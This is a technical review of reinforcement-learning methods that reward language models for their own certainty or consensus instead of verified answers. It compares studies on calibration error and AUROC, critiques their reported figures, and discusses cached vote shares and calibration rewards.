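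Accuracy also depends on which tokens are included in the average. When Lu and colleagues rewarded only the certainty of the most certain tenth of tokens in each response, accuracy rose quickly and later dropped a long way. Rewarding only the least certain tenth preserved more of the early improvement, and accuracy ended at about 60%. The most certain tokens are probably easy continuations that carry little information about whether the solution is right. This is consistent with Prabhudesai and colleagues' findings about the position of informative tokens.

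Lu and colleagues built their method, SIF, on this observation. It sorts the tokens of each response by certainty and compares responses at ten levels, from the most to the least certain tokens. One response beats another if it is more certain on at least eight levels, and it earns a reward if it beats three quarters of its competitors. SIF excludes responses that are too short. For the three models, its last checkpoints averaged 26.2%, 39.2% and 45.3% on the 12 benchmarks, more than Intuitor's best checkpoints. A reward based entirely on certainty can therefore avoid the collapse, at least over the length of these runs. The reported accuracies don't establish whether certainty remained a good estimate of accuracy under SIF.

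Models trained on certainty rewards can also lose their early gains without collapsing. When Qwen3-1.7B was trained with Intuitor for 40 steps on the test questions themselves, its average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 42.6% to 45.4% at an intermediate checkpoint, then fell to 42.7% by the end. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would miss this rise and fall.

### Deciding when to stop

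Accuracy peaks partway through most of these runs, so stopping early is an obvious remedy. In training on DAPO, accuracy peaked at about the same step on each of the held-out tests, so any one of them could have been used to pick a good checkpoint for the others. Shafayat and colleagues also set aside 1% of DAPO as a labeled validation set, and stopping when accuracy on that set peaked left accuracy on the other tests close to its best.

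The reward curve is a poor substitute for such a set. On DAPO, it jumped when accuracy was already falling. On the 2024 AIME, it approached its maximum without any fall. Lu and colleagues tried using the level of self-certainty itself, by admitting only responses at or below 56 to the updates. They chose the limit by looking at where accuracy had begun to decline in an earlier run, which takes labels as well. Final accuracy was 64.3%, compared with 62.7% without the limit, and peak accuracy was slightly lower. (In this comparison, unrestricted Intuitor lost only seven points from its peak, so the same reward can do very different amounts of damage.)

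One percent of DAPO is about 174 problems. A team with correct answers to that many relevant questions can measure accuracy on them directly, with a standard error of at most about four percentage points. It would not need consensus to estimate overall accuracy, but it would still need some signal to tell which individual answers to trust.

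## Tests of whether certainty still separates right from wrong answers after training

Training curves show averages, which can't show whether a model is more certain of its right answers than of its wrong ones. Testing this requires running a trained checkpoint on questions with known answers and comparing its certainty on right and wrong responses. Jin and colleagues ran the most direct test of this kind for certainty rewards in language models, using programming problems.

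### Four certainty rewards on programming problems

Jin and colleagues started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned to write long chains of reasoning from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. They trained five copies of it on 6,753 competitive programming problems, with 64 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem. Four each received a different certainty reward: self-certainty, negative entropy, log-probability or probability disparity. The fifth was an RLVR run, in which the reward came from running each program on test cases. They then measured accuracy on version 5 of LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent, self-contained programming problems.

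The certainty rewards worked at first. Accuracy peaked at 16.6% under negative entropy (step 30) and at 15.1% under log-probability (step 50), while the RLVR run reached 15.4% at step 100. All four certainty runs then leveled off or declined, and the self-certainty run was down to 9.3% by step 200. Other measurements show how much the models had changed by step 100:

| Measure | Near the start | Four certainty runs, step 100 | RLVR run, step 100 |
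|---|---|---|---|
| Response length, in tokens | about 7,300 | 731 to 1,049 | about 5,300 |
| Self-certainty | 23.8 | 30.6 to 36.2 | 24.5 |
| Average negative log-probability per token | 1.05 | 0.10 to 0.21 | 0.92 |
| Reasoning-related tokens | 12.5 | 4.2 to 5.3 | 11.4 |
| Repetition ratio | 0.001 | 0.017 to 0.030 | 0.002 |

The third row is easier to read as a probability. At the start, the tokens the model wrote had a geometric mean probability of about 0.35 (e^−1.05). This rose to between 0.81 and 0.90 in the certainty runs, but only to 0.40 in the RLVR run.

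Self-certainty rose sharply in all four certainty runs, although only one of them rewarded it. The measures moved together in these runs, but they can disagree, as the four-token toy distributions showed.

All four rewards are averages over tokens, so a short response gets no direct bonus for having fewer terms. Responses shrank anyway, probably because long reasoning contains many points where the model could go several ways, and leaving those points out raises the average. Long responses can also reach high certainty. Jin and colleagues report that in longer runs with 16 rollouts, three of the rewards (all except self-certainty) ended with responses of about 8,000 tokens, close to the limit of 8,192, and almost no entropy. This is hard to reconcile with the lengths at step 100 unless the responses first shrank and then grew into repetition.

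### Certainty on right and wrong programs

At step 105, the researchers had each model write eight programs for each of the 279 problems in their version of LiveCodeBench, for a total of 2,232 programs per model. They then compared each model's right and wrong programs on all four certainty measures.

Their statistic is the rank-biserial correlation, *r*, which equals 2 × AUROC − 1, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Across all pairs of one right and one wrong program, *r* is the share in which the right program has higher certainty minus the share in which the wrong one does.

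The model trained on self-certainty and the models trained on the other three rewards all had a lower *r* than the RLVR model on all four measures. Their certainty was higher than the RLVR model's on both right and wrong programs, and the two distributions overlapped more. So a team that rewards one of these four certainty measures can't expect another of them to remain an independent check.

*r* depends only on the order of the programs, so it would stay the same if training raised certainty equally for right and wrong ones. The uniform inflation that Jin and colleagues propose therefore doesn't explain a lower *r*. Suppose three right programs have self-certainty 26, 25 and 23.5, and three wrong ones have 24, 23 and 22. The right program is ahead in eight of the nine pairs, so *r* is 0.78. If training adds 10 to the right programs and 11.7 to the wrong ones, the right program is ahead in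 only five pairs, and *r* falls to 0.11. A lower *r* means that the order of the programs is worse, which is more serious than inflation because recalibration can't repair it.

The comparison also appears to pool programs from all 279 problems. A high *r* could therefore mean that certainty is higher for the right programs among eight attempts at one problem, or only that it is higher on easy problems, where more of the programs are right. Response length may matter too. A response that reaches the token limit before the program is complete is always wrong, and the RLVR model, which averaged about 5,300 tokens, must have hit that limit far more often than models that wrote about 1,000. If unfinished responses have lower certainty, they account for some of the RLVR model's better separation.

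### Limits of the LiveCodeBench test

Jin and colleagues report the correlations only as chart labels, so the size of the loss is hard to state. The loss appears in every comparison they describe, but each model comes from a single training run.

They don't report the same test for the untrained model. The result therefore shows that certainty separates right from wrong programs less well after certainty training than after RLVR, but not how well it separated them before training. RLVR might have improved the separation, in which case part of the difference is a gain from RLVR rather than a loss from certainty training. Results from another group, described below, make this a real possibility.

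Step 105 is also late in the run. Jin and colleagues took checkpoints from the self-certainty run and trained them for 40 more steps with test-case rewards. Accuracy reached 15.1% from the step 50 checkpoint, about the same as RLVR from scratch, but only 12.0% from step 105. So the model they tested for separation had already lost abilities that 40 steps of correct feedback didn't restore. Anyone using certainty rewards would want to stop earlier, so it would be more useful to know whether certainty still ranked programs well at step 30 or 50, when accuracy peaked.

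The test also doesn't cover the case in which certainty training worked best. With Qwen3-4B, a larger model, the self-certainty reward produced 41.5% accuracy on LiveCodeBench version 5, compared with 34.6% for RLVR, and the advantage lasted through step 105. Entropy still fell toward zero in the certainty runs at this size, so the model became both more accurate and much more confident. The reported results don't establish whether its confidence still indicated which answers were right. The smaller model's accuracy gains look less impressive because, in a version of the experiment with longer responses, a copy trained on random rewards scored 15.2%, above the best certainty-trained copy at 14.5%.

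Jin and colleagues did not test consensus. They left out majority voting because two programs can look different and behave identically, so counting votes requires running them or establishing in some other way that they are equivalent.

### What training on correct answers does to confidence

Some of the damage might come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from rewarding certainty. RLVR is the natural control because its reward depends only on whether the answer is right.

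A reward of this kind never penalizes certainty about a wrong answer. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that the objective itself causes overconfidence. Their proposition that any optimal model puts all its probability on a single correct response is too strong, since a model that divides its probability among several correct responses earns the same reward. They argue more convincingly that a model's probabilities change gradually from one question to a similar one, while correctness can change abruptly, so confidence the model gains on questions it solves carries over to similar ones it gets wrong.

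The size of the effect varies between experiments. In the LiveCodeBench runs, RLVR raised self-certainty by 0.7, while the certainty rewards raised it by 6.8 to 12.4. The average negative log-probability fell by 0.13 under RLVR and by 0.84 to 0.95 under the certainty rewards. So on that model, RLVR raised confidence at most about a seventh as much as the certainty rewards did.

Ma and colleagues measured separation both before and after RLVR, which the LiveCodeBench study did not do. They trained Qwen3-8B, with long-reasoning mode off, on mathematics and code in separate runs, using 8 rollouts per problem. Besides the ECE, they report a positive calibration error (PCE), which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. In the table, confidence on the mathematics tests comes from token probabilities. They don't specify the kind of confidence for the code tests (the last three rows).

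| Test | Accuracy | ECE | PCE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.7% → 90.4% | 0.075 → 0.054 | 0.078 → 0.104 | 0.743 → 0.726 |
| AIME 2024 | 27.5% → 42.5% | 0.461 → 0.370 | 0.431 → 0.505 | 0.750 → 0.736 |
| AIME 2025 | 20.0% → 29.2% | 0.486 → 0.469 | 0.483 → 0.556 | 0.796 → 0.742 |
| AMC 2023 | 63.2% → 76.1% | 0.204 → 0.160 | 0.255 → 0.277 | 0.832 → 0.850 |
| AMC 2024 | 49.4% → 63.9% | 0.329 → 0.264 | 0.315 → 0.370 | 0.759 → 0.693 |
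| LiveCodeBench v5 | 22.8% → 32.0% | 0.482 → 0.393 | 0.478 → 0.522 | 0.634 → 0.693 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 19.6% → 27.8% | 0.458 → 0.386 | 0.397 → 0.411 | 0.659 → 0.788 |
| HumanEval+ | 90.2% → 94.4% | 0.077 → 0.083 | 0.068 → 0.083 | 0.802 → 0.821 |

ECE improved on seven of the eight tests, mostly because accuracy rose toward confidence that was already too high. PCE got worse on all eight. AUROC fell on four of the five mathematics tests and rose on all three code tests. Most of the changes are small, and each AIME has only 30 problems, so the individual figures are noisy.

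The PCE and ECE must use different weights, because the PCE sums over only some of the bins yet is larger than the ECE in many rows. Ma and colleagues also plot average confidence on the 2024 AIME, which rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during training. That can't be the confidence used in the table, because an average of 0.88 with accuracy at 27.5% would make the ECE at least 0.60, and the ECE in the table is 0.46. Neither discrepancy affects the before-and-after comparison of AUROC.

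In the code rows, which use the same benchmark version as the LiveCodeBench study, RLVR improved the ranking of programs from 0.634 to 0.693. If RLVR has the same effect in that study, a certainty-trained model could rank programs worse than an RLVR model even if certainty training had not weakened its ranking. This is only a possibility, because the code rows come from a larger model of a different kind. On mathematics, an RLVR model would be easier to match, since RLVR slightly weakened the ranking.

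### Confidence stated in words

A model can also state its confidence as a number after its answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset whose answers depend on several paragraphs. They left the relevant paragraphs intact in a third of the questions, removed one in another third and removed both in the rest, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They then asked the starting model and an RLVR model to state their confidence with each answer, and compared the two.

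| Questions | Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA | After RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Six other datasets | Before training | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Six other datasets | After RLVR | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. After RLVR, the ECE and the Brier score both equal the error rate, 0.37 on HotpotQA and 0.46 elsewhere, and the AUROC is exactly chance. A model that gives nearly 100% confidence to every answer produces this pattern, as in the saturated case in the table of ten questions. On HotpotQA the ECE still improved because accuracy rose by 23 points. On the other datasets accuracy hardly changed, and the uniformly high confidence made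 calibration worse.

The untrained model's stated confidence barely separated right from wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.54, so there was little separation for training to remove. Damani and colleagues also scored the RLVR model's answers by averaging the probabilities of the tokens in the final answer. This score had an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA and 0.60 on the other datasets. Its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.36, which puts the average probability near 0.99. The model had almost always settled on an answer during its reasoning, so the answer tokens were nearly certain, but the small remaining differences still carried information about correctness. The paper doesn't report this score for the untrained model.

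RLVR can reverse the usual relation between confidence and accuracy at some tokens, making the model more confident when it is heading toward a wrong answer. *Momentum for Reasoning* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tracked "critical tokens" during RLVR on mathematics problems. These are the 10% of tokens in a response with the highest entropy, restricted to those whose probability has moved away from the untrained model's by a set amount, which leaves 5% to 10% of the text. Their average entropy started at about 1.6 and fell during training on both right and wrong rollouts, but it fell faster on wrong ones and ended lower.

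A certainty score built only from critical tokens would then tend to rank wrong answers above right ones. The evidence is a pair of curves, without an AUROC, and the curves compare different tokens at different times. The set of critical tokens is empty before training, because no token has moved yet, and it grows from 4.3% of tokens early in training to 8.6% at the end. Restricting the set to high-entropy tokens also leaves out most of the response, often including the final answer, where Prabhudesai and colleagues found confidence most informative.

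### Rewarding accurate confidence

The losses under RLVR are not an unavoidable result of reinforcement learning, because a different reward can prevent many of them. Damani and colleagues propose RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), in which the model writes an answer and a confidence *q*, and the reward is

$$r=z-(q-z)^2$$

where *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward works out to

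$$\mathbb{E}[r]=p^{2}-(q-p)^{2}$$

The second term is smallest when *q* = *p*, so the best confidence to state is the true probability. The reward is then *p*², which is largest for the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 0.6 earns 0.36 on average and stating 1.0 earns 0.20.

Under some scoring rules, the model would earn more by giving an answer it expects to be wrong than by giving its best answer. If the penalty were the logarithmic loss, the expected reward with an accurate confidence would be *p* minus the entropy of a coin with bias *p*. At *p* = 0.5 this is 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, while an answer certain to be wrong, with a stated confidence of 0, earns 0. Damani and colleagues therefore require a scoring rule with bounded values.

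RLCR reached 62.1% accuracy on HotpotQA, close to RLVR, with an ECE of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.69. On the six other datasets, its ECE was 0.21 and its AUROC 0.68. One limit of the reward is that training with it may lower accuracy, although the theorem rules this out at the optimum. In Ma and colleagues' mathematics tests, RLCR scored 32.8% on the 2024 AIME, against 40.0% for an RLVR model that also stated its confidence, but the average difference across all five tests was under one percentage point.

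Training may also worsen discrimination. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) followed RLCR and two similar methods during training and found that the Brier score and ECE improved while AUROC got worse. It attributes this to the models sampling only a few distinct confidence values per question, which left training little to choose between. Adding a supervised stage before reinforcement learning doubled the number of distinct values and improved all three measures. Without that stage, the pattern was the reverse of the one in the simple mathematical model of separate questions, where the ranking survived and calibration failed.

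RLCR needs the correct answers, so a team without them can't use it. Some methods instead use consensus as the target for stated confidence, so the quality of the consensus matters both as a sign of accuracy and as a training target.

### Agreement after training

The studies so far measure token probabilities or stated confidence. The closest published evidence on consensus is *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026), which measures agreement among repeated answers before and after RLVR. It groups the sampled answers to a question by meaning and computes the entropy of the group shares, known as semantic entropy. The confidence score is e raised to minus that entropy, so it equals 1 if all answers agree and 0.5 if they split evenly into two groups. This score is lower than consensus when the groups are unequal. If eight answers split six, one and one,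 consensus is 0.75 and the score is 0.48.

They trained one model from each of three families on 10,000 HotpotQA questions and tested on four question-answering datasets. These are the averages over the four:

| Model family | ECE before | ECE after RLVR | AUROC before | AUROC after RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.173 | 0.186 | 0.747 | 0.767 |
| Qwen | 0.259 | 0.258 | 0.788 | 0.782 |
| Mistral | 0.201 | 0.206 | 0.743 | 0.748 |

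RLVR barely changed either measure on average, but the Llama model's results changed more. Agreement became a better signal of correctness on HotpotQA, the data the model trained on, where AUROC rose from 0.705 to 0.809 and accuracy rose from 18.8% to 30.8%. It became a worse signal on NQ-Open, a set of general-knowledge questions, where AUROC fell from 0.736 to 0.696, the ECE rose from 0.119 to 0.169, and accuracy stayed the same.

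This result doesn't carry over to majority-vote rewards, because RLVR's reward doesn't depend on agreement. When every rollout on a question is wrong, RLVR leaves the model's answers unchanged, but a majority-vote reward reinforces the most common wrong answer, which pushes the model toward agreement on questions where agreement is misleading.

A second experiment by Yu and colleagues also suggests that this push matters. They added a reward for right rollouts that agree with the others in the group and for wrong rollouts that disagree with them. The average ECE fell to between 0.11 and 0.13 and AUROC rose to between 0.80 and 0.87, while accuracy stayed close to that of the RLVR models. How well agreement indicates accuracy seems to depend on how much wrong rollouts agree with the others.

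No published study appears to report the AUROC or the ECE of consensus before and after training with a majority-vote reward. The nearest is *TTCL* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which combines such a reward with one for confidence and reports both measures, but for the model's stated confidence, not for the share of votes. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows individual problems through majority-vote training and finds that the model got worse on more problems than it learned. On MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse on 53.8% of the problems and learned 0.2%. For Qwen3-4B, which already solved 74.4% reliably, the figures were 0.8% and 0.4%. These shares suggest how often majority-vote training makes a model worse, but they don't measure whether the final consensus is higher for right answers than for wrong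 ones.

Such a study could find little at the end of training if almost every vote is unanimous by then. Suppose a model trains on 30 test questions until the vote is unanimous on 28 of them, and its answers are right on 18 of the 30. The AUROC of consensus is 0.58 if the model gets both of the non-unanimous questions wrong, and 0.44 if it gets both right. Any other outcome lies in between, so after a run like the stable one on the 2024 AIME, consensus can't rank the questions much better than chance. How well consensus separates right from wrong answers earlier in training, when accuracy is still rising and votes are still split, remains an open question. Groups that train on benchmarks with known answers could measure this from data they already collect, since they need only the vote share and the correctness of the winning answer for each question at each saved checkpoint.

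## Experiments that fix the confidence target in advance

In most of the experiments so far, rewarding a model for its own confidence or agreement made that signal a worse guide to accuracy. Three other studies seem to contradict this, because they trained models on confidence or consensus without an answer key and calibration error fell on at least some tests. In two of them, the researchers measured the signal before this training and used that measurement as the target, so the target could not rise along with the model's confidence.

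### Stated confidence that copies an earlier vote

Test-Time Calibration Learning (TTCL), the method of Zhang, Peng and colleagues, trains on unlabeled test questions, as TTRL does. It also asks the model to write a confidence between 0 and 1 after each answer. Let *q*(*a* | *x*) be the share of a question's 32 rollouts that give answer *a*, and let *a_i* and *c_i* be the answer and the stated confidence of rollout *i*. Each rollout gets two rewards:

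$$r_i^{\text{corr}}=\mathbb{1}\bigl[a_i=\arg\max_a q(a\mid x)\bigr],\qquad r_i^{\text{cal}}=-\bigl(c_i-q(a_i\mid x)\bigr)^2$$

The correctness reward is the usual majority-vote reward, and it applies only to the tokens of the reasoning and the answer. The calibration reward applies only to the tokens of the stated confidence, so a badly chosen confidence doesn't lower the reward for a good solution.

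In the earlier example with 16 rollouts, seven gave the answer 204, a vote share of 0.44. A rollout that answers 204 and states a confidence of 0.9 gets a calibration reward of −0.21, while one that states 0.44 gets almost exactly 0. A rollout that answers 210, which had four votes, does best by stating 0.25. So the model gains nothing by stating a higher confidence than the vote supports. But the correctness reward keeps pushing agreement up.

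This creates a problem for the calibration reward, since its target is the vote share. As the rollouts converge on one answer, the share approaches 1, and the stated confidence follows it. Zhang, Peng and colleagues therefore keep the vote shares in a cache. They sample 32 rollouts per question from the untrained model and store the shares, and both rewards use the stored shares instead of the current ones. After each epoch (one pass through the questions), they move the stored shares 1% of the way toward the shares they have just observed:

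$$q_{\text{cache}}^{(e+1)}=(1-\eta)\,q_{\text{cache}}^{(e)}+\eta\,q^{(e)},\qquad \eta=0.01$$

The cache changes during training, but more slowly than the model. Training lasted 10 epochs on most tests, and by the last epoch the untrained model's shares still had a weight of 91% in the targets. On the small AMC and AIME sets, training lasted 40 epochs and that weight fell to 68%.

The four groups of questions from the mathematical model show why this can work. Suppose the rollouts become unanimous in the first epoch and the stated confidence matches its target exactly. Average stated confidence then ends at 78% after 10 epochs and 84% after 40, while accuracy is 76.25%. The four groups keep their order, so the AUROC stays at 0.73. Consensus measured on the same trained model would be 100%, with an AUROC of 0.50. Stated confidence remains useful because it preserves the consensus from before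 training.

The cache also penalizes answers that first appear during training. If none of the original 32 rollouts gave a particular answer, its stored share is zero. A model that later reaches this answer gets no correctness reward and loses calibration reward for any confidence in it, even if the answer is right.

### How much the error bound guarantees

Zhang, Peng and colleagues prove that their calibration objective is close to an ideal one. Write *c* for the stated confidence, *s* for the vote share and *p\** for the probability that the response is right. Then for any way of stating confidence,

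$$\Bigl|\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(c-s)^2\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[(c-p^{*})^2\bigr]\Bigr|\le 2\,\mathbb{E}\,|s-p^{*}|$$

The proof factors the difference between the two squares as (*p\** − *s*)(2*c* − *s* − *p\**). The second factor is at most 2 in absolute value because *c*, *s* and *p\** all lie between 0 and 1.

The bound is useful only if the vote share is already close to the probability of being right, and checking that requires labels. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, notes that a model cannot determine on its own which of its samples are correct. In Ding's results for gpt-4.1 on GPQA, average consensus exceeded accuracy by 41 points, so the vote share was off by at least 0.41 on average and the bound was at least 0.82. Neither side of the comparison can exceed 1, so a bound of 0.82 rules out very little.

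Read literally, the bound is loose even for a perfectly calibrated signal. Any given answer to a question is either right or wrong, so *p\** is 0 or 1. Suppose each question has two answers, with vote shares of 0.70 and 0.30, and the leading answer is right 70% of the time. The vote share is then perfectly calibrated, but its average distance from *p\** is 0.42, which gives a bound of 0.84. It is more informative that the calibration reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the vote share, so TTCL can at best produce a confidence as good as the stored vote.

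### Calibration and discrimination after TTCL

TTCL lowered ECE in all 24 combinations of three models and eight tests, and raised AUROC in all 23 where AUROC could be calculated. The table shows some of these results, with the value before training on the left of each arrow.

| Model and test | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 80.6% → 86.6% | 0.98 → 0.88 | 0.155 → 0.029 | 0.670 → 0.866 |
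| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 20.4% → 28.3% | 0.95 → 0.33 | 0.739 → 0.065 | 0.652 → 0.856 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 84.4% → 89.0% | 0.99 → 0.77 | 0.183 → 0.131 | 0.717 → 0.830 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 12.8% → 15.3% | 0.95 → 0.48 | 0.822 → 0.330 | 0.596 → 0.798 |
| Qwen3-8B, SimpleQA | 2.2% → 3.5% | 0.93 → 0.39 | 0.906 → 0.352 | 0.564 → 0.623 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, TriviaQA | 36.9% → 50.2% | 0.86 → 0.17 | 0.451 → 0.335 | 0.522 → 0.639 |
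| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AIME 2025 | 0% → 0% | 0.85 → 0.11 | 0.853 → 0.114 | none |

These improvements are large, but the untrained models were poorly calibrated. Their stated confidence averaged 0.85 or more, even on tests where they were nearly always wrong. Replacing those numbers with almost any vote-based estimate would have lowered the ECE.

Some of the reported figures are inconsistent. An ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, but for the untrained Qwen3-4B on MATH-500 the reported ECE is 0.155 and the gap is 0.178. Most such discrepancies are small. A more serious one is for the trained Qwen3-4B on the general-knowledge questions of NQ, where the reported ECE is 0.155 and the gap is 0.31. The direction of the results doesn't depend on these cases.

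The remaining errors show where vote shares are a poor target. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, Qwen3-8B's stated confidence still averaged 0.39, while only 3.5% of its answers were right. On TriviaQA, the Llama model was underconfident, with an average stated confidence of 0.17 when half its answers were right. Underconfidence can arise when wrong answers are spread across many alternatives. If 35% of rollouts give one answer and every other answer is rare, the leading answer may be right far more than 35% of the time.

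TTCL can raise confidence as well as lower it. Zhang, Peng and colleagues also applied it to models already trained with RLCR, which uses correct answers to reward accurate stated confidence. On MATH-500, TTCL raised the average confidence of one such Qwen3-4B model from 0.77 to 0.91, close to its accuracy of 90.4%. It helped most where the RLCR training carried over poorly to new tasks. A Qwen3-8B model that had RLCR training on mathematics had an ECE of 0.730 on NQ, which TTCL reduced to 0.290. Where that model's confidence already ranked answers very well, TTCL made the ranking slightly worse. Its AUROC fell from 0.936 to 0.907 on the 2024 AIME, and it also fell on the 2025 and 2026 exams.

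Zhang, Peng and colleagues compared TTCL with four ways of getting confidence from a model without further training. The strongest asks the model whether its proposed answer is true and uses the probability of "True" as the confidence. Its average ECE for Qwen3-4B on the four mathematics tests was 0.248, against 0.112 for TTCL. The paper did not compare TTCL with the vote share of the untrained model, which is the most natural baseline. A team could record those shares before ordinary TTRL and attach them to the final answers without a calibration reward. TTCL has the advantage that a single response comes with its own confidence, but this comparison would show how much of the improvement comes from the stored votes alone.

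### Training without the cache

Zhang, Peng and colleagues tested what the cache prevents by training Qwen3-4B on the 2024 AIME with targets taken from the current rollouts. They plot four questions on which the model converged on a wrong answer. As the share of rollouts giving that answer rose toward 1, the average stated confidence also rose.

This is the failure that the equations predict, and it shows that stating confidence separately from the answer doesn't prevent it if the target changes with the model. The evidence is limited, though, because the four questions are selected examples from a test of 30. Zhang, Peng and colleagues don't report an ECE or an AUROC for this run, so there is no overall measurement of the cache's benefit.

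Whether the target is graded also seems to matter. In another version, the model's confidence target was 1 if its answer matched the majority and 0 if it didn't. Accuracy was similar, but calibration was much worse on all four tests and for both models. For Qwen3-4B on the 2024 AIME, the ECE was 0.595, compared with 0.065 for TTCL, and the AUROC was 0.574, compared with 0.856. A model that always gives the majority answer gets the highest reward by always stating a confidence of 1, so this target saturates no matter how early the vote is taken.

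Shafayat and colleagues tested stored targets for answers only. Before training, they had Qwen2.5-Math-7B vote on each training problem, and they used the winning answers as labels throughout training. Training was much more stable than with live votes, and performance was comparable. Stored labels remove the incentive to give the same answer to every problem, because answering "1" everywhere earns reward only on problems where "1" won the original vote. Consensus can still rise. Shafayat and colleagues did not measure calibration.

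### Preferences from a frozen model

van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, also measured confidence before training, but turned it into a ranking of responses. Their method (RLSF) takes the ten most likely first tokens for each question and lets the frozen model complete a response from each. The confidence of a response is its probability disparity, averaged over the tokens of the final answer only. Responses with higher confidence then count as preferred over those with lower confidence.

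One version uses these preferences to train a reward model that predicts which response is preferred, then trains the language model on the reward model's scores with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The other trains the language model on the preferences with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no reward model. The table gives accuracy and ECE, both in percent. MultiArith is a set of arithmetic word problems, and CommonsenseQA and ARC Easy are multiple-choice tests.

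| Model and test | Accuracy before / PPO / DPO | ECE before / PPO / DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, ARC Easy | 97.0 / 97.0 / 97.1 | 16.12 / 5.12 / 18.83 |
| Gemma 2 2B, GSM8K | 85.6 / 88.1 / 84.7 | 12.24 / 12.54 / 17.43 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MultiArith | 98.1 / 98.8 / 96.1 | 7.43 / 7.81 / 10.52 |
| Phi-2, CommonsenseQA | 54.5 / 61.1 / 59.8 | 25.12 / 19.64 / 30.91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 53.7 / 58.6 / 50.7 | 42.86 / 41.92 / 38.15 |
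| Qwen2.5-7B, MultiArith | 79.4 / 78.1 / 71.6 | 20.75 / 18.35 / 25.12 |

With PPO, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell on four of the six tests and rose slightly on two. With DPO it rose on five of the six, although both versions learned from preferences that the frozen model supplied. Measuring the target in advance is therefore not enough to protect calibration. DPO may have harmed calibration more because it directly raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, and those responses include the answer tokens on which van Niekerk and colleagues measure the ECE.

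The frozen target isn't needed to explain the largest improvement, on ARC Easy. Gemma was right on 97% of the questions, so overconfidence could account for at most 3 points of its ECE of 16.12. The other 13 or more must have come from answers where confidence was too low, so raising confidence would reduce the ECE. On CommonsenseQA, Phi-2's accuracy rose by 6.7 points and its ECE fell by 5.5, so the gain in accuracy could explain the better calibration.

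The PPO version still did well compared with rewards based on human preferences. When van Niekerk and colleagues used a reward model trained on such preferences, the ECE rose by 2 to 8 points in all four of their mathematics comparisons. They don't report an AUROC for any version, so it's unclear whether confidence became a better or worse guide to which answers were wrong.

They warn that RLSF can reinforce errors the model already makes with high confidence, and that optimizing a model against its own probabilities creates a closed loop. For future work, they suggest repeating the procedure, with the trained model producing the next set of preferences. Each round would then measure the confidence of a model that the previous round had trained to be confident, so the target would change with the model once per round.

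### An entropy reward with lower calibration error

The third study does not fix the confidence target in advance. In *Toward IIT-Inspired Consciousness in LLMs*, Akbari, Sameti and colleagues (2026) designed rewards based on integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness. For comparison, they trained the same 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with an accuracy reward and with an entropy reward modeled on Agarwal and colleagues' work. They trained the models on mathematics problems and tested them on unfamiliar material using Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic.

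| Measure | Before training | Accuracy reward | Entropy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, accuracy | 89% | 90% | 92% |
| MATH-500, ECE | 0.214 | 0.242 | 0.194 |
| Countdown, accuracy | 30% | 37% | 43% |
| Countdown, ECE | 0.237 | 0.212 | 0.133 |
| Countdown, accuracy of a vote among five responses | 58% | 57% | 45% |

The model trained on entropy had the lowest ECE on both tests, and Akbari and colleagues concluded that its probabilities are a reliable guide to correctness. That conclusion is too strong, because both results have ordinary explanations, even though the reward was the model's own entropy, the kind of live signal that failed elsewhere. On MATH-500, the original ECE was 0.214, and with 89% accuracy, overconfidence could account for at most 0.11 of it. So about half of the error or more was underconfidence, which a reward for certainty tends to reduce. On Countdown, accuracy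 rose by 13 points, which could explain why the ECE fell by about 10. Akbari and colleagues don't describe how they computed confidence or report the AUROC.

In the last row of the table, voting among five responses raised the untrained model's accuracy on Countdown from 30% to 58%, but the entropy-trained model's only from 43% to 45%. A vote adds little when the responses nearly always agree, so entropy training probably made the model repeat its answers, including wrong ones. If so, the ECE improved while consensus became a poorer guide to accuracy.

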